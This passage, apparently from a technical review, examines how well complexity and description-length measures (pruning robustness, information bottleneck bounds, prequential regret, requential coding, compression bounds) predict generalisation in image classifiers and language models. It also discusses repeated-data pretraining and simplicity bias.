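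Judging a measure by its worst case is relevant to penalties, because a penalty acts on one network with one set of settings, and a measure that does well on average can still fail there. But the test is harsh, since one failure among thousands of comparisons is enough to reject a measure. Some measures were reliable for most of the changes tested, and most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training examples.

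### When the correlation comes mostly from dropout

A study of compressibility shows how much the grid of networks tested can make a result look stronger than it is. In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021) measured the smallest fraction of weights that a network can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. They trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and compared this fraction with the gap between training and test error rates.

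| Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.65 |
| Only dropout varies | 0.70 |
| Only depth varies | 0.23 |
| Only width varies | 0.16 |
| Only data augmentation varies | 0.01 |
| Only weight decay varies | 0.00 |
| Average of the five settings | 0.22 |

The overall score is higher than that of several strong measures from earlier work, but most of it seems to come from dropout. Dropout may train a network to tolerate missing weights and also narrow the gap between training and test loss, without either effect causing the other. Weight decay is the setting most like a complexity penalty, and the correlation disappeared when only weight decay varied.

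Kuhn and colleagues use the fraction of weights that remain after pruning, not the number. This matters because the number, though closer to a description length, had an overall $\tau$ of only 0.04. Wider networks keep more weights after pruning and still generalise better, so a measure that rises with width has the wrong sign for that setting, even if it works well for others.

### Adding the encoder's information about the data

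Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, combined two kinds of information: what a representation retains about its input, and what the encoder has learned from the training set. Earlier work had conjectured that the gap is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;Z)} + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $I(X;Z)$ is the information that the representation $Z$ holds about the input $X$. The memorising encoder is a counterexample, because it retains one bit per input but fails on half of the new ones. Kawaguchi and colleagues repair the bound by adding a term for the encoder. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, they prove that with high probability

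$$\text{gap} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{I(X;Z\mid Y) + I(\phi;S)}{n}}.$$

Here $I(\phi;S)$ is the information that the encoder $\phi$ contains about the training set $S$. The other term, $I(X;Z\mid Y)$, is the information that the representation $Z$ contains about the input $X$ beyond what the label $Y$ provides, so it can be zero for a representation that keeps only the label. This term also replaces an exponential in the old bound. For a representation with 20 bits of this extra information, the new bound contains 20 where the old one had at least $2^{20}$, or about a million.

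The proof works in three steps:

1. Suppose the encoder is fixed in advance. For a given label, its representations almost always fall within a typical set of about $2^{I(X;Z\mid Y)}$ values. The remaining values are so rare that they add only a term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.
2. On the typical set, the gap depends on how far the frequencies in the training sample stray from the true ones. This contributes about the square root of the logarithm of the set's size, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so the information appears without an exponential.
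3. Now let the encoder depend on the data. It almost always belongs to a set of about $2^{I(\phi;S)}$ encoders. A union bound makes the result hold for all of them at once, as in the code-length theorem, which adds $I(\phi;S)$ to the total.

The bound holds at every layer, so we can use the layer that gives the lowest value. Early layers retain almost everything about the input but contain few trained weights, while later layers retain less about the input and contain more weights. Kawaguchi and colleagues estimated both terms for the network with the lowest test loss in their main experiment.

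| Representation | About the input | Encoder, about the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input itself | 57,783 | 0 | 57,783 |
| After the first layer | 17,790 | 3,714 | 21,504 |
| After block 1 | 15,429 | 948,900 | 964,330 |
| After block 2 | 7,695 | 2,124,700 | 2,132,400 |
| After block 3 | 5,330 | 5,824,400 | 5,829,700 |

These estimates measure how spread out a network's representations are, and are not literal counts of bits. Identifying one of the 15,000 training images takes at most 13.9 bits, yet the estimate for the input is over 57,000. Kawaguchi and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each representation for the measurement and use an upper limit on the information, which equals the average squared distance between representations divided by twice the noise variance. Even the lowest total is too large for a useful guarantee, because dividing it by 15,000 and taking the square root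 gives about 1. The estimates could still rank networks correctly, and the experiments tested whether they do.

### The CIFAR-10 correlations

Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, one for each combination of three depths, three weight-decay levels, three batch sizes, five samples and four random starts. The table gives correlations with the gap in cross-entropy. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks.

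| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Representations' information, average layer | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Representations' information, lowest layer | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Sum of both terms, lowest layer | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The same, with weights averaged over random starts | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Training loss alone | −0.84 | −0.81 |

The combination does better than either part, as the theory suggests. But in the last row, from the paper's appendix, training loss alone, with its sign reversed, predicts the gap about as well as the best information measure, which weakens the result considerably. This happens because all the networks trained for 200 epochs, whatever loss they had reached, and those that fitted their data less closely had narrower gaps. Their training accuracy ranged from 54% to 100%. Jiang and colleagues had stopped their networks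 at equal loss to avoid this problem.

According to the same appendix, networks with narrower gaps tended to have lower test loss (correlation 0.65) but higher test error (correlation −0.59). Picking the network with the narrowest gap would often have meant picking one that made more mistakes.

In a smaller experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, with and without an information bottleneck penalty. Without the penalty, the information in the representations had a Pearson correlation of 0.30 with the gap. With it, the correlation was −0.04, and no information measure had a correlation above 0.09, even after including the encoder's term. The penalty may have lowered the measured information in ways that did not affect the gap. It may also have made the networks more alike in measured information, which would weaken any correlation.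 The task had only 50 training points, so the result is a reason for caution rather than a general finding.

### Prequential regret

In 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids estimating information in thousands of dimensions. Prequential regret is the excess of the prequential code length over the final network's training loss, and they calculate it as follows:

1. Divide the training set into about 40 blocks, each larger than the last. Encode the labels of the first block by treating all classes as equally likely, which takes 3.32 bits per label for ten classes.
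2. Train the network on the blocks encoded so far, starting from the weights it already has. Then measure its loss on the next block, in bits, and add this to the total. Repeat until every block has a code.
3. Train on the whole training set and measure the final network's total loss on those same examples.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the total code length.

A large regret means that the labels were hard to predict in advance but easy to fit afterwards. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, using the same grid of settings as Kawaguchi and colleagues. Regret per example had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the gap in loss, compared with 0.25 for the estimated information in the weights. For the gap in error rates, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.08. They report correlations of at least 0.9 for 99 networks on CIFAR-100.

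The contrast between 0.92 and 0.25 exaggerates the improvement. The 0.25 is one of the weakest results in the earlier study, and the same estimate had a correlation of 0.66 on MNIST. Kawaguchi and colleagues' best combined measure, which Yang and colleagues leave out of their table, reached 0.85 on CIFAR-10. Its Spearman correlation was 0.86, close to the 0.88 for regret.

The figures also come from different networks, because Yang and colleagues reused the earlier results but trained new networks for their own measure, with an initial learning rate ten times higher. They counted only networks with a training accuracy above 85%, while the earlier statistics for CIFAR-10 include networks with much lower accuracy. On CIFAR-100, 57 of the 99 networks came from a series in which only the amount of dropout changed, so dropout could account for much of that correlation, as it seems to for pruning.

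### How much of the correlation is built in

The regret per example and the gap have nearly the same formula:

$$\frac{\text{regret}}{m} = \text{average loss on blocks not yet used for training} - \text{training loss},$$

$$\text{gap} = \text{test loss} - \text{training loss},$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples. Each block is new to the network that predicts it, so the first term of the regret is a running average of test losses over the course of training. Because the blocks grow, half of the labels get their codes from networks that have already trained on at least 44% of the data.

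The formulas for regret and the gap also subtract the same training loss. If networks differed only in how closely they fitted their training data, the correlation between regret and gap would therefore be exactly 1, whatever the description lengths of their weights. Every block after the first serves as held-out data before it becomes training data, although Yang and colleagues describe regret as a signal from the training set alone, with no need for held-out data.

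Comparing regret with a simpler quantity would help to separate the two explanations. The last block on CIFAR-10 contains about 1,800 images, and the loss on that block before training on it, minus the final training loss, directly estimates the gap. If regret predicts the gap no better than this estimate does, the correlation is no evidence for a link with description length. Yang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

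Calculating regret with their schedule also takes about six times as much training as a single ordinary run on the full dataset. Like the prequential code itself, regret cannot serve as a penalty.

Three small networks trained on CIFAR-100 with very strong weight decay had negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on any description length. They underfitted badly, with training accuracy below 25%, and each final network predicted its own training labels worse than the earlier networks had predicted them in advance. Yang and colleagues reasonably exclude such cases from their theory, which assumes that the network fits its training labels well. However, this leaves out the networks with the heaviest penalty.

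### A bound that the split alone makes vacuous

Yang and colleagues also turn regret into a bound on test error. They imagine drawing $m+n$ examples and splitting them at random into $m$ training examples and $n$ test examples. Because their code for the weights depends on which examples are in the training set, the description has to include the split as well as the weights. For 50,000 training and 10,000 test examples, the split takes

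$$\log_2\binom{60{,}000}{10{,}000} \approx 39{,}000\ \text{bits}.$$

This is enough to make the bound vacuous for a network with no training errors, even if its regret is zero. The theorem can rule out a number of test errors only if a random split would produce that outcome with a probability below a certain threshold. Consider the worst outcome, in which the network gets all 10,000 test examples wrong and every training example right. A random split puts all 10,000 errors in the test set with probability

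$$\frac{1}{\binom{60{,}000}{10{,}000}} \approx 2^{-39{,}000}.$$

The threshold is this same number multiplied by $\delta/2$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability, and by another factor of at most 1. It is always lower than the probability of the worst outcome, so the theorem does not rule out a test error of 100%. This is true whatever the sizes of the two sets, so more data would not help. Intuitively, a description that contains the split can specify a predictor that is right on the training examples and wrong on all the others.

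The paper's version of the bound for randomised training has the same problem at this size. With no training errors and no regret, it allows an error rate of up to about 42% over all 60,000 training and test examples, but getting every test example wrong would give only 16.7%. The bound therefore adds no support to the observed correlation. The theorem relating regret to the description length of the weights does not depend on it.

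### Small changes in training that reverse the trend

Even a real correlation may not hold when the training method changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested how complexity measures respond to changes that barely affect a network's accuracy. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on increasing amounts of Fashion-MNIST and calculated the path norm, one of the better norm measures in the 2019 study.

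| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | Falls steadily from about 100,000 |
| Adam, 0.01 | Is near 0.1 and changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | Falls by four orders of magnitude from as much as 1,000,000 |

Test error changed similarly in all three cases. When Zhang and Louis added wrong labels instead of more data, changing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reversed the path norm's trend. After the network had fitted all its training examples, the norm slowly fell under gradient descent with momentum but rose a hundredfold under Adam at the same learning rate.

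This is partly because a network's weights can change size without changing its outputs. Many networks contain normalisation layers that cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. Zhang and Louis prove that, for a network whose outputs do not depend on this scale, raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay to match can make the weights grow without limit, while the network computes the same function at every step as it would have with the original settings. The gap stays the same, but any measure that depends on the weights' raw size grows with them. The usual PAC-Bayes measures have this flaw, though a description length could avoid it by using a code that ignores the scale.

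The PAC-Bayes measure from the 2019 study was less sensitive to the optimiser, but while it reflected the training settings, it hardly varied with the difficulty of the task. Zhang and Louis trained the same network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the measure took nearly the same values on all three, even though the test errors clearly differed and fell at different rates as the training set grew.

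A contrasting measure is based on functions instead of weights. It is the probability that a network with random weights correctly labels the whole training set. The negative logarithm of this probability is a code length for the labels. The resulting PAC-Bayes bound ranked the three datasets correctly, fell with the error as the amount of data grew, and rose smoothly with the share of wrong labels. The calculation used two-class versions of the datasets.

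This measure also reflects how well a predictor does. The probability of a whole set of labels is the product of the probabilities of each label given those before it, so the code length is the prequential code length of a predictor that averages over all the random networks that fit the labels so far. The code should be short when that predictor generalises well. Zhang and Louis approximate the probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes very wide networks, so the measure does not depend on the optimiser or on the weights that training finds. They acknowledge that it therefore cannot explain why one training method works better than another. For the same reason, it cannot serve as a penalty on an individual network.

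### The tight compression bounds

Zhang and Louis also question the bounds in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, which Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022. These bounds add a complexity term to the training error of a compressed network with quantised weights. Zhang and Louis recalculated both terms for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with training sets of different sizes.

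The training error of the compressed network was large and rose towards its test error as the training set grew. The paper concludes that this error, rather than the complexity term, accounts for most of the bound's value. The bound is tight partly because the compressed network fits its training data poorly, whereas the original network would fit them almost perfectly. The KL divergence in the complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set on either dataset.

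The flat divergence is the weaker of these objections. The bound divides the divergence by the number of examples, so it still tightens as the data grow. A compressed network with a fixed number of adjustable values may also have a roughly constant code length by design. The large training error is a more serious problem for the claim in the paper's title. The guarantee remains valid for the compressed network, but much of that network's small gap comes from a worse fit to the training data, as it did for the networks that Dziugaite and Roy trained by minimising a bound. The guarantee does not explain why the original network fits its training data so closely and still does well on new examples.

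## Language models: code length, scale and repeated data

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Large language models often have almost no gap between training and test loss, with or without a penalty, because developers usually pretrain them with one pass through a very large collection of text.

When the model reaches a token during that pass, it has not yet trained on it, so the loss on that token is a test loss for the current model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, prove that when examples are drawn independently, the expected loss on the next training example equals the current model's expected test loss. After the pass, the model may do slightly better on old tokens than on new ones, but each old token has influenced the weights only once. *Compute-Optimal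 LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* describes the gap after few passes as extremely small compared with the rest of the loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text and from patterns the model failed to learn.

A complexity penalty therefore has almost no gap to narrow in single-pass training. When text is scarce, however, more passes can lower the test loss. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on only 100 million tokens. A model with 257 million weights had a test loss of 5.03 nats per token after one pass and 3.88 after eight. With their batch size, one pass is only about 380 weight updates, so the model had learned too little by then to overfit.

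### How repeated text opens a gap

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text again, but from the second pass onwards the training loss is no longer measured on unseen tokens.

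Repeating data can start to raise held-out loss early in training. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights for 100 passes over 75 million tokens. Its loss on held-out text reached a minimum of 4.015 at pass 16 and then rose for the rest of the run. Training loss normally keeps falling when data is repeated, so the gap would have widened by more than the rise in held-out loss.

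The number of safe passes over the training data varies between models. With an ordinary weight decay of 0.1, the best pass count Xu and colleagues tried was 16 for a model with 140 million weights, 8 for one with 257 million and 32 for one with 664 million.

### Requential coding

Relating this overfitting to complexity requires measuring the description length of a large language model, and the usual codes overstate it. At 4 bits per weight, a billion-weight model has a length of 4 billion bits, even if it was trained on a single page. The prequential code sends the training data instead of the weights, so its length includes every unpredictable detail of the text, most of which the model never retains.

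*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the real text in the code with text that the model itself generates. The method uses two language models, a student and a teacher, which usually start from the same weights.

1. The teacher trains on a batch of real text, which moves it slightly ahead of the student.
2. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using a random seed that the sender and receiver share.
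3. The sender accepts one candidate, by a rule that gives the accepted text the same distribution as text sampled from the teacher.
4. The sender transmits that candidate's number, and the student trains on the batch.
5. The process repeats with the next batch of real text.

A receiver who has the student's starting weights can regenerate each accepted batch from its number and repeat the training to get exactly the same student, without the teacher or the real text.

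For example, suppose the student gives equal probability to 2,000 possible next words, and the teacher gives equal probability to 1,000 of these and none to the rest. Sending one particular word in the student's code takes about 11 bits. But half of the student's samples are among the teacher's 1,000 words, so choosing one of those takes about 1 bit, which is the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's. For a batch of 1,000 such words, about one candidate sequence in $2^{1000}$ is acceptable, so sending its number takes about 1,000 bits, compared with 11,000 bits for a particular sequence. If the two distributions are identical, the first candidate will do, however unpredictable the text is.

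Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected message length at each step is at most

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) + 2\log_2\left(1 + D(Q\,\|\,P)\right) + 5.21 \text{ bits},$$

where $Q$ is the teacher's distribution over whole batches and $P$ is the student's. For the batch of 1,000 words, this comes to 1,025 bits. The total code length is therefore close to the sum of the divergences over all training steps.

Sending a model this way would be impossible in practice, since the sender might have to search through $2^{1000}$ candidates for one batch. But a bound on the gap only requires the short code to exist, so Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without running the search. They sample the student's training text directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training.

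They tested the requential code on models with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens. The code length per token was one to two orders of magnitude shorter than with the prequential code. The requential code described the whole model in fewer than 4 bits per weight, whereas the prequential code for web text was longer than the raw 32-bit weights. Even prequential regret, which isn't a valid code for a model, was well above the requential code length.

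Finding a code length for an existing model (the teacher) requires first training a student to imitate it. The method encodes the student exactly, but the student only approximates the teacher, which matters when interpreting these results.

### Larger models can have shorter codes

Qiu and colleagues found that larger models had shorter code lengths than smaller ones at the same loss, even though a count of weights always ranks larger models as more complex. They trained models with up to a billion weights on web text and measured each one's code length when it reached the final loss of the smallest. They found the same pattern for text split into single characters and for small images, with models of up to 247 million weights.

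Averaging the predictions of several models had a similar effect. An ensemble of eight models, each with 77 million weights, reached a single model's final loss with a shorter code, despite having eight times as many weights.

Larger models and ensembles learn more from each batch, so they can reach a given loss with less information from the teacher. They may be learning simpler functions, but some of the difference may arise because decoding a larger model takes more computation at every step. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models might also compress further if the code used more computation on them.

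These comparisons also hold the loss constant rather than the gap between training and test loss. They show that a model with more weights does not necessarily take more bits to encode, but they don't show that using fewer bits narrows the gap.

### Bounds for language models

The code-length theorem needs several changes before it can apply to language models, because tokens in a text depend on one another, cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the raw weights take far too many bits to encode. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) overcame these problems in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models.

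They treated each whole document as one independent example. To limit the loss, they mixed each prediction with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. Every token then has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so its loss is at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, for example, the maximum is about 19 bits.

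To shorten the code, Lotfi and colleagues used SubLoRA, which keeps the random starting weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of numbers. A fixed formula uses these numbers to calculate the changes to the full set of weights. SubLoRA limits code length through a constraint instead of a penalty, but the trade-off is the same, since fewer trainable numbers give a shorter code and a higher training loss. They chose how many numbers to train by looking for the lowest bound.

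The bounds covered models with more than 800 million weights. However, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* reports that the method has to compress a model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades its performance.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) reduced the need for compression by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. A training set has far more tokens than documents, so the same code length adds less to the bound. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights and generates good text. The guarantee is narrower, however, because it covers new draws of the next token in contexts from the training data but doesn't directly cover new contexts.

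*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* tightened the token-level bound by taking into account how much the loss varies. For a slightly smoothed model with rounded weights, the result is

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{rounding loss}.$$

Here $C$ is approximately $L\ln 2/D$, where $L$ is the code length in bits and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss, and the rounding loss is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights. The largest term is proportional to $C$, rather than to $\sqrt{C}$ as in the earlier token-level bound.

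One worked example in the paper is a model with 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed amount of computation. $C$ is then about 0.1, and the bound allows test loss to exceed training loss by about 1.8 nats per token. Since the training loss is about 2, the bound guarantees a test loss of at most about 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. The bound is still very loose for a model whose true gap is close to zero.

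A fixed number of bits per weight also prevents the main term from shrinking with scale. If the numbers of weights and tokens both double, $C$ stays the same. Larger models had better bounds only because their training loss, loss variation and rounding loss were lower.

Requential coding removes this obstacle. Qiu and colleagues found that the code length grows more slowly than the number of weights, so $C$ falls as models and datasets grow together. For a character-level text model with 247 million weights, the upper bound on the gap was 0.26 nats per character. If the trend continued indefinitely, the bound would approach zero. But the true gap was probably already tiny at every size, because these models trained on fresh data. The tighter bound helps explain why large models generalise, but it doesn't show that lowering complexity closes the gap.

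### A bound that is lowest after one pass

Repeated data are a harder test of the bound because there is then a gap between training and test loss to predict. Qiu and colleagues calculated the bound for a model trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens. Training loss fell throughout, but the complexity term rose faster, and the bound was lowest after about one pass.

The code length $L$ and the number of training tokens $D$ grow together on fresh text. When text is repeated, $D$ stays the same while the teacher continues to learn details of the training set. The student needs more bits to match the teacher, so $C$ rises with every pass. A code for the final weights at 4 bits each would not show this increase, because its length would be the same after every pass.

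The prediction has the right direction but seems far too pessimistic about timing. Xu and colleagues also used 100 million tokens, and their models with ordinary weight decay reached their lowest test loss after 8 to 32 passes, more than a nat below their loss after one pass. The comparison is rough because the models and training settings differ, and because Qiu and colleagues plot training loss, complexity and the bound for their run but not measured test loss.

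The bound is pessimistic partly because its main term multiplies the model's bits by $\ln V$, which is 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The MDL rule gives a bit of model the same weight as a bit of data. If another pass over the training set added 0.1 bits per training token to the model's code, training loss would have to fall by 0.07 nats to compensate under the MDL rule, but by at least 0.75 nats under the bound.

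The requential code also never gets shorter, even if the model later forgets some of what it learned. Using this bound to decide when to stop training would therefore probably mean stopping too soon, much as Dziugaite and Roy gave up accuracy for better guarantees. Qiu and colleagues do not use their bounds to guide training, which they leave for future work.

### Strong weight decay and noisy inputs

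Simpler methods have already lowered test loss on repeated text. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, they tuned the number of passes, learning rate and model size, and the lowest test loss they reached was about 3.75. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

They then tuned weight decay as well. The best value ranged from 0.8 for their smallest model to 3.2 for the largest, which is about 30 times the standard setting. Test loss now fell steadily as models grew, and a model with 300 million weights reached 3.57.

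Xu and colleagues found a similar improvement with half as much text. They also tried masked inputs, which replace a random share of the tokens in a passage with a blank marker. Their objective is

$$\text{loss on the original text} + 0.4 \times \text{loss on the masked text},$$

where the share of masked tokens varies between 0 and 50%. The model still has to predict the original next token, but it can rely less on recognising the exact passage. The table shows test loss in nats per token after training on 100 million tokens, for one random start.

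| Training | 72M weights | 140M | 257M | 664M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 4.87 | 4.96 | 5.03 | 5.02 | 5.30 |
| Repeated, ordinary weight decay | | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 | |
| Repeated, strong weight decay | 3.62 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Strong weight decay and masked inputs | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.40 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

Strong weight decay accounts for much more of the improvement than masking does. The table may overstate the effect of strong weight decay, though, because Xu and colleagues fixed the learning rate at 0.0002 for the runs with ordinary weight decay and tuned it for the others. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate in both cases and still found a clear benefit from strong weight decay.

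Masking gave a small improvement at every model size. For the largest model, it lowered the average loss over five random starts from 3.347 to 3.317. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, although it requires more computation.

Noise seems to help more when weight decay is weak. With a weight decay of only 0.033, Chen and colleagues lowered their minimum test loss from 4.015 to 3.841 by replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones, and to 3.910 by masking 15% instead. Their best combination replaced 5% of the tokens, reversed half of the passages and sometimes trained the model to predict a token further ahead. Test loss then reached its minimum of 3.805 at pass 68, so the model could learn from the same text for about four times as long before overfitting.

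Much of this benefit may overlap with that of weight decay. Xu and colleagues also trained diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked tokens. At 257 million weights and with ordinary weight decay, the diffusion model had a test loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for the usual kind of model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the usual model's was 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper limits on the loss, so the two models are roughly equal under strong weight decay.

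All these figures are test losses. The gap between training and test loss probably narrowed as well, since strong weight decay and noise both make it harder to memorise the training text, but test loss alone doesn't show by how much.

### Ensembles of overfitted models

Kim and colleagues reduced test loss further by averaging several independently trained models. Averaging eight models with 300 million weights each gave a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for one. Extrapolating from fitted curves, they estimate that a single model could reach 3.43 if it grew without limit, and that an unlimited number of such models could reach 3.17.

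Large ensembles did better when each member was trained for about twice as many passes as the best single model, with half its weight decay. This made the individual models overfit more, but their averaged predictions were better on new text. Choosing the members with the smallest gaps between training and test loss would therefore have given a worse ensemble.

The ensemble's advantage did not depend on keeping all its weights. Kim and colleagues trained a single model with 300 million weights on a mixture of the real text and text generated by the ensemble, and it reached a loss of 3.36. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that an ensemble can have a short description, although their ensembles shared one teacher and one stream of training text.

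None of these methods adds a code length or an entropy to the training loss. They may reduce the information a model holds about its training text, but the test losses are not enough to show this. SubLoRA restricts code length during pretraining, but this raises training loss considerably. Wu and colleagues' BackSlash penalises an estimate of code length in language models, but its penalty is close to an adjustable norm penalty. It therefore remains unclear whether penalising bits directly would work better than well-tuned weight decay when training text is repeated.

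### Excess description length in fine-tuning

Strong weight decay does not always help. Kim and colleagues found no benefit from it when they continued pretraining Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Averaging eight models did raise mean accuracy on three mathematics tests, from 35.8% to 40.6%.

A model that has already completed pretraining holds a great deal of information from earlier data, so its total description length reveals little about what further training added. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a task. Their excess description length, or EDL, is

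$$\text{EDL} = \text{prequential code length} - n \times \text{test loss of the final model},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. EDL is large if the model predicted the examples badly when it first met them but predicts new ones well after training.

Prequential regret subtracts the final training loss where EDL subtracts the test loss. The difference between the two measures is exactly the generalisation gap:

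$$\frac{\text{regret}}{n} = \frac{\text{EDL}}{n} + \text{gap}.$$

So regret includes both learning that carries over to new examples and overfitting to the training examples. A network that memorises random labels from ten classes but gives each class equal probability on new inputs has a regret and a gap of 3.32 bits per example each, and its EDL is zero. If it makes confident guesses on new inputs, its test loss is higher than 3.32 bits and its EDL is negative.

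Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to raise test loss. Chen and colleagues' model did not meet this condition after pass 16.

EDL is meant to distinguish fine-tuning that draws out an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. A few examples may be enough to show the model which task to perform if it already has the ability, but teaching a new ability can require much more data. In one of the paper's toy models, a task consists of several separate concepts, and the learner must see each at least once. With ten equally common concepts, this takes about 29 random examples on average. The information gained per example rises as the learner gets close to having seen every concept, then falls once further examples are redundant.

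The paper's evidence for this distinction is theoretical, with experiments left to a companion paper. EDL includes the test loss, so it can't be used as a training penalty. But it could help evaluate one, because a penalty that removes only memorised details should narrow the gap between training and test loss without lowering EDL.

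## Where low complexity and a small gap come apart

If training already favours simple functions, adding a complexity penalty may have little further effect. Researchers at Oxford measured this preference on Boolean functions, which take a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs and return a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs can form 128 patterns, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$.

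In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) gave a small ReLU network random weights up to ten billion times and recorded which function each untrained network computed. The frequencies followed a law under which the most common function should appear about once in every 89 networks. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never come up twice.

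To measure simplicity, they wrote each function's 128 answers as a string and estimated its compressed length with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is related to the methods in common file compressors. The frequent functions all had short compressed lengths, in line with the upper limit

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, $K(f)$ is its complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for the network. After training on some of the patterns, the network made more errors on the rest when the target function was more complex.

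The entropy of a function's outputs would be a poor substitute for compressed length here. A function that copies its first input has a short description, but it outputs 1 for exactly half of the input patterns, so its outputs have the maximum entropy of 1 bit. A typical random function has almost the same entropy but no short description.

### Weakening the preference for simplicity

The spread of the random weights made little difference in the ReLU network, so this experiment could not show whether the preference for simplicity causes good generalisation. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied this preference by using ten-layer tanh networks, in which a wider spread of initial weights weakens it. They trained networks with a spread of either 1 or 8 until the networks fitted 64 of the patterns perfectly, then tested them on the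 other 64.

On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias towards simple functions made many more errors. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the others usually learned simpler ones. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. Choosing at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than guessing on any target.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the networks with the weaker preference for simplicity, whose random weights have a spread of 8, produce each of the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as often as the average function. Such a network can still be more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose a function's probability is proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, where $K$ is its complexity in bits. The total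 probability of all functions with complexity $K$ is then proportional to $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$. At $\alpha = 1$ the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.8$, a given 50-bit function is about a trillion times as likely as a given 100-bit function, but there are so many more 100-bit functions that the network is about a thousand times as likely to compute one of them as a 50-bit one.

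The spread of the weights could also cause the errors by changing how gradient descent proceeds. To test this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks from the untrained ones. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of patterns fits 64 random examples about 0.1% of the time. The predictions were close for both spreads, even though the calculation leaves out gradient descent.

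The pattern was similar for images. With 1,000 training images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, a wider spread of initial weights raised test error. On MNIST, the stronger preference helped less when a quarter or half of the training labels were wrong.

A preference for simplicity therefore helps when the target is simple by the same measure. All learners do equally badly when their results are averaged over every possible target. Suppose we fixed a random string of 128 answers and measured each function's complexity by how much it differed from that string. Some targets that look random would then be simple, and the function that always outputs yes would be complex. A learner that favoured simple functions by this measure would do well on targets where the Oxford networks failed, and badly on many where they succeeded.

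### Capping complexity directly

Mingard and colleagues also capped complexity explicitly by discarding every learned function above a certain compressed length. When the cap was below the target's complexity, learners given 100 training patterns usually could not fit them. Error was lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity.

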